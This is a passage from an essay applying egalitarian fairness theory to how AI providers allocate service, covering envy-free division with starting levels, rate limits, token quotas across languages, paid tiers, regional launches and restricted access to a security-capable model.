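*Fair Allocation with Initial Utilities* turns equality of outcome into a test for envy. Write b for a person's starting level and u(X) for the value that person places on a bundle X of resources. Person i has no complaint against person j if

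bᵢ + uᵢ(Xᵢ) ≥ bⱼ + uᵢ(Xⱼ)

If each session is worth 10 to both Leila and Hugh, dividing the eight sessions equally leaves her with 50 and him with 90, so she has a complaint. Giving her six sessions and him two leaves both with 70, so neither has a complaint.

Two further rules stop this test from recommending levelling down. The first is that nobody can have a complaint against a person who received nothing, however well off that person already was. If there were only three sessions, Leila could take them all and reach 40, and the division would count as fair although Hugh was still at 50. The second is that the division must hand out every resource, since a school could otherwise satisfy the test by cancelling all the sessions.

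A fair division in this sense may not exist, even under a more lenient test in which a complaint doesn't count if removing one item from the other person's bundle would end it. Suppose two people divide four sessions. One starts at 1 and gains 3 from each session, and the other starts at 10 and gains 10 from each. If the first person gets three sessions and the second gets one, they finish at 10 and 20. The second person still has a complaint, because the first person's sessions are counted at what they would be worth to the second, which gives 1 + 2 × 10 = 21 even after removing one. Every other way of dividing the four sessions also fails the test.

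A complaint from the better-off person is hard to take seriously here, and the paper proposes a different test that some division can always satisfy. The test sets aside the resources that the worse-off person needs, by their own valuation, to reach the other's starting level, and compares only the rest. People can reach such a division by taking turns to choose, with those at the lowest level choosing alone until they catch up with the next. If sessions are worth 10 to both students, Leila takes four to reach Hugh's level of 50, and then they take two each. If a session is worth only 5 to her, she takes all eight before Hugh gets a turn.

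The method requires knowing everyone's starting level, measured on a common scale. This is realistic for a school with test scores, or for ARMMAN, which can see how much each mother uses its health programme. A company that sells a general assistant knows very little about how well its users' lives are going. The method would also give users a reason to pretend to be worse off.

### Limits on use

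An AI provider can run only so many requests at once, so at busy times one user's request can delay another's. Suppose a provider can handle 1,000 requests an hour, but ninety light users want five each and ten heavy users want 100 each, 1,450 in total. If the provider turns requests away at random, users get on average about 69% of what they asked for, or 3.4 requests for a light user and 69 for a heavy user. If it limits each user to 55, the light users get all five requests and the heavy users get 55.

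The limit on requests narrows the gap between users and raises the level of those who get least, because every request that heavy users give up goes to someone else. Whether this increases welfare depends on what the requests are for, since a heavy user may be managing a clinic's records while light users are writing birthday poems.

At night the same limit could be pure levelling down. If half of each group is awake, they want 725 requests, which the provider can easily handle. A limit of 55 would turn away 225 of these and leave half the machines idle. That would save some electricity but help nobody. The provider should apply the limit only when capacity is short.

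Equal limits can also produce unequal service. Companies often measure use in tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes. If a model breaks an Amharic sentence into three times as many tokens as its English translation, an allowance that covers 30 questions in English covers only ten in Amharic. That gap does not help the worst-served users or protect anyone else. Counting questions of similar length instead would close it, and would slightly reduce service for English speakers only when the system is busy.

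### Paid tiers that fund free use

A gap in service between paying and free users can benefit the free users. Suppose a provider has 1,000 users, and 100 of them pay $20 a month for a better service that costs $12 to run. The other 900 pay nothing. The subscribers bring in a surplus of $800 a month, or about 89 cents for each free user. If the provider gave everyone the same service, nobody would have a reason to subscribe, and without advertising or public money the free service would disappear.

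Maximin, the priority view and Rawls's reasoning about inequalities that benefit the least advantaged all support the paid tier in this case. Many pluralist egalitarians should accept it too. With a tenth of users subscribing, even a pluralist who gives equality a weight of 0.2 would keep the paid tier if it raised each free user's welfare by more than an eleventh of what each subscriber gained.

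A provider that pays out its whole surplus as dividends cannot use this defence, because its subscribers are not supporting its free users. The defence also justifies a gap only as large as the funding requires. Some providers might slow down free answers even when machines are idle, to persuade more people to pay. If that brought in 20 more subscribers, the surplus would rise by $160, or about 18 cents for each of the remaining 880 free users. The delay would benefit those users only if the provider spent the money on them and 18 cents' worth of extra service made up for the slower answers.

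Closing the gap may also cost providers less than they suggest. If Xu's method of saving the expensive model for selected questions works outside tutoring, a provider could give free users nearly the same quality and charge for things that use more capacity, such as speed or volume.

Differences in speed have to be assessed separately. Anthropic charges extra for faster output. If that money pays for more machines, other customers lose nothing. If paying only moves some customers ahead in a queue for the same machines, everyone behind them waits longer, and the worst-served users end up worse off unless the provider uses the money to help them in some other way.

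### Where a service is available

Providers often launch a service in some countries before others. A rule that nobody gets a new model until everyone can have it would close this gap by levelling down. If a model is ready for ten countries now and needs six more months of work for an eleventh, making the ten wait does not speed up the eleventh launch and may even delay it, since the first launches bring in money and reveal faults. Waiting can still help people in the eleventh country if they compete directly with people in the other ten, as freelance translators do, because a head start for some can take work from the rest.

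The reason for a delay matters more than its length. A provider that has not yet tested its medical answers in Swahili may protect Swahili speakers by waiting, though a clear warning might protect them just as well and let them decide whether to use the service. If the law forbids a service, the provider may have no choice, and any complaint should go to the government.

Providers skip some countries because too few people there can pay. Leaving these countries out does not protect anyone, and it helps the worst-served users only if the money saved goes to them. It does not follow that a provider must launch everywhere, since launching may cost more than it is worth to the people it would reach. But these people are often poor, so a prioritarian would spend more per person to reach them than to improve the product again in a rich country. A basic version that works over text message could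 be a better use of the money than the full product.

### Models for approved organisations only

Restricting access to Claude Mythos 5.2 has to be justified on different grounds, as a way to protect third parties, such as the people whose bank or hospital an attacker might target. Mythos is the same underlying model as Fable, the version with strong safeguards that anyone can use, so the restriction saves little computing power and does not obviously pay for anyone else's access.

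That can be a good justification even if nearly all users are harmless. If one person in 100,000 would use the unrestricted model for a serious attack, opening it to a million people would give it to about ten attackers. The users who lose out are mostly people with legitimate questions that Fable's safeguards block, such as biology students or owners of small websites. A refusal inconveniences most of them, while an attack on a hospital could kill people who never used either model.

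Anthropic could close the gap by giving everyone Mythos, which would improve service for Fable's users but expose third parties to more danger. It could also withdraw Mythos altogether. Unlike the software fault that ruined some users' answers, withdrawal might protect someone, because even an approved organisation can leak or misuse its access. But it would also take a tool away from the people who find and repair security flaws, making everyone who relies on their work less safe. Restricted access can therefore benefit people who cannot get it, provided that the approved organisations share what they find.

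An application process protects people better than taking users' word for who they are, as the models in IatroBench did. An organisation that applies for access can be asked to prove what it does and can lose its access later.

The process can still be unfair to those it leaves out. A volunteer who maintains widely used free software may need Mythos more than a large bank does, but the bank has lawyers to fill in the forms. Meta's extra review of prominent accounts was unfair in a similar way, favouring business partners over people at greater risk. Excluding an organisation because it is small or has no contacts at the company protects nobody. The provider could fix this by helping small applicants through the same security checks as everyone else.

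The case for restricting access to Mythos also weakens as other models match its abilities. Once anyone can download a model that is just as good at finding security flaws, attackers no longer need Mythos, and the restriction mainly keeps out people who follow the rules.
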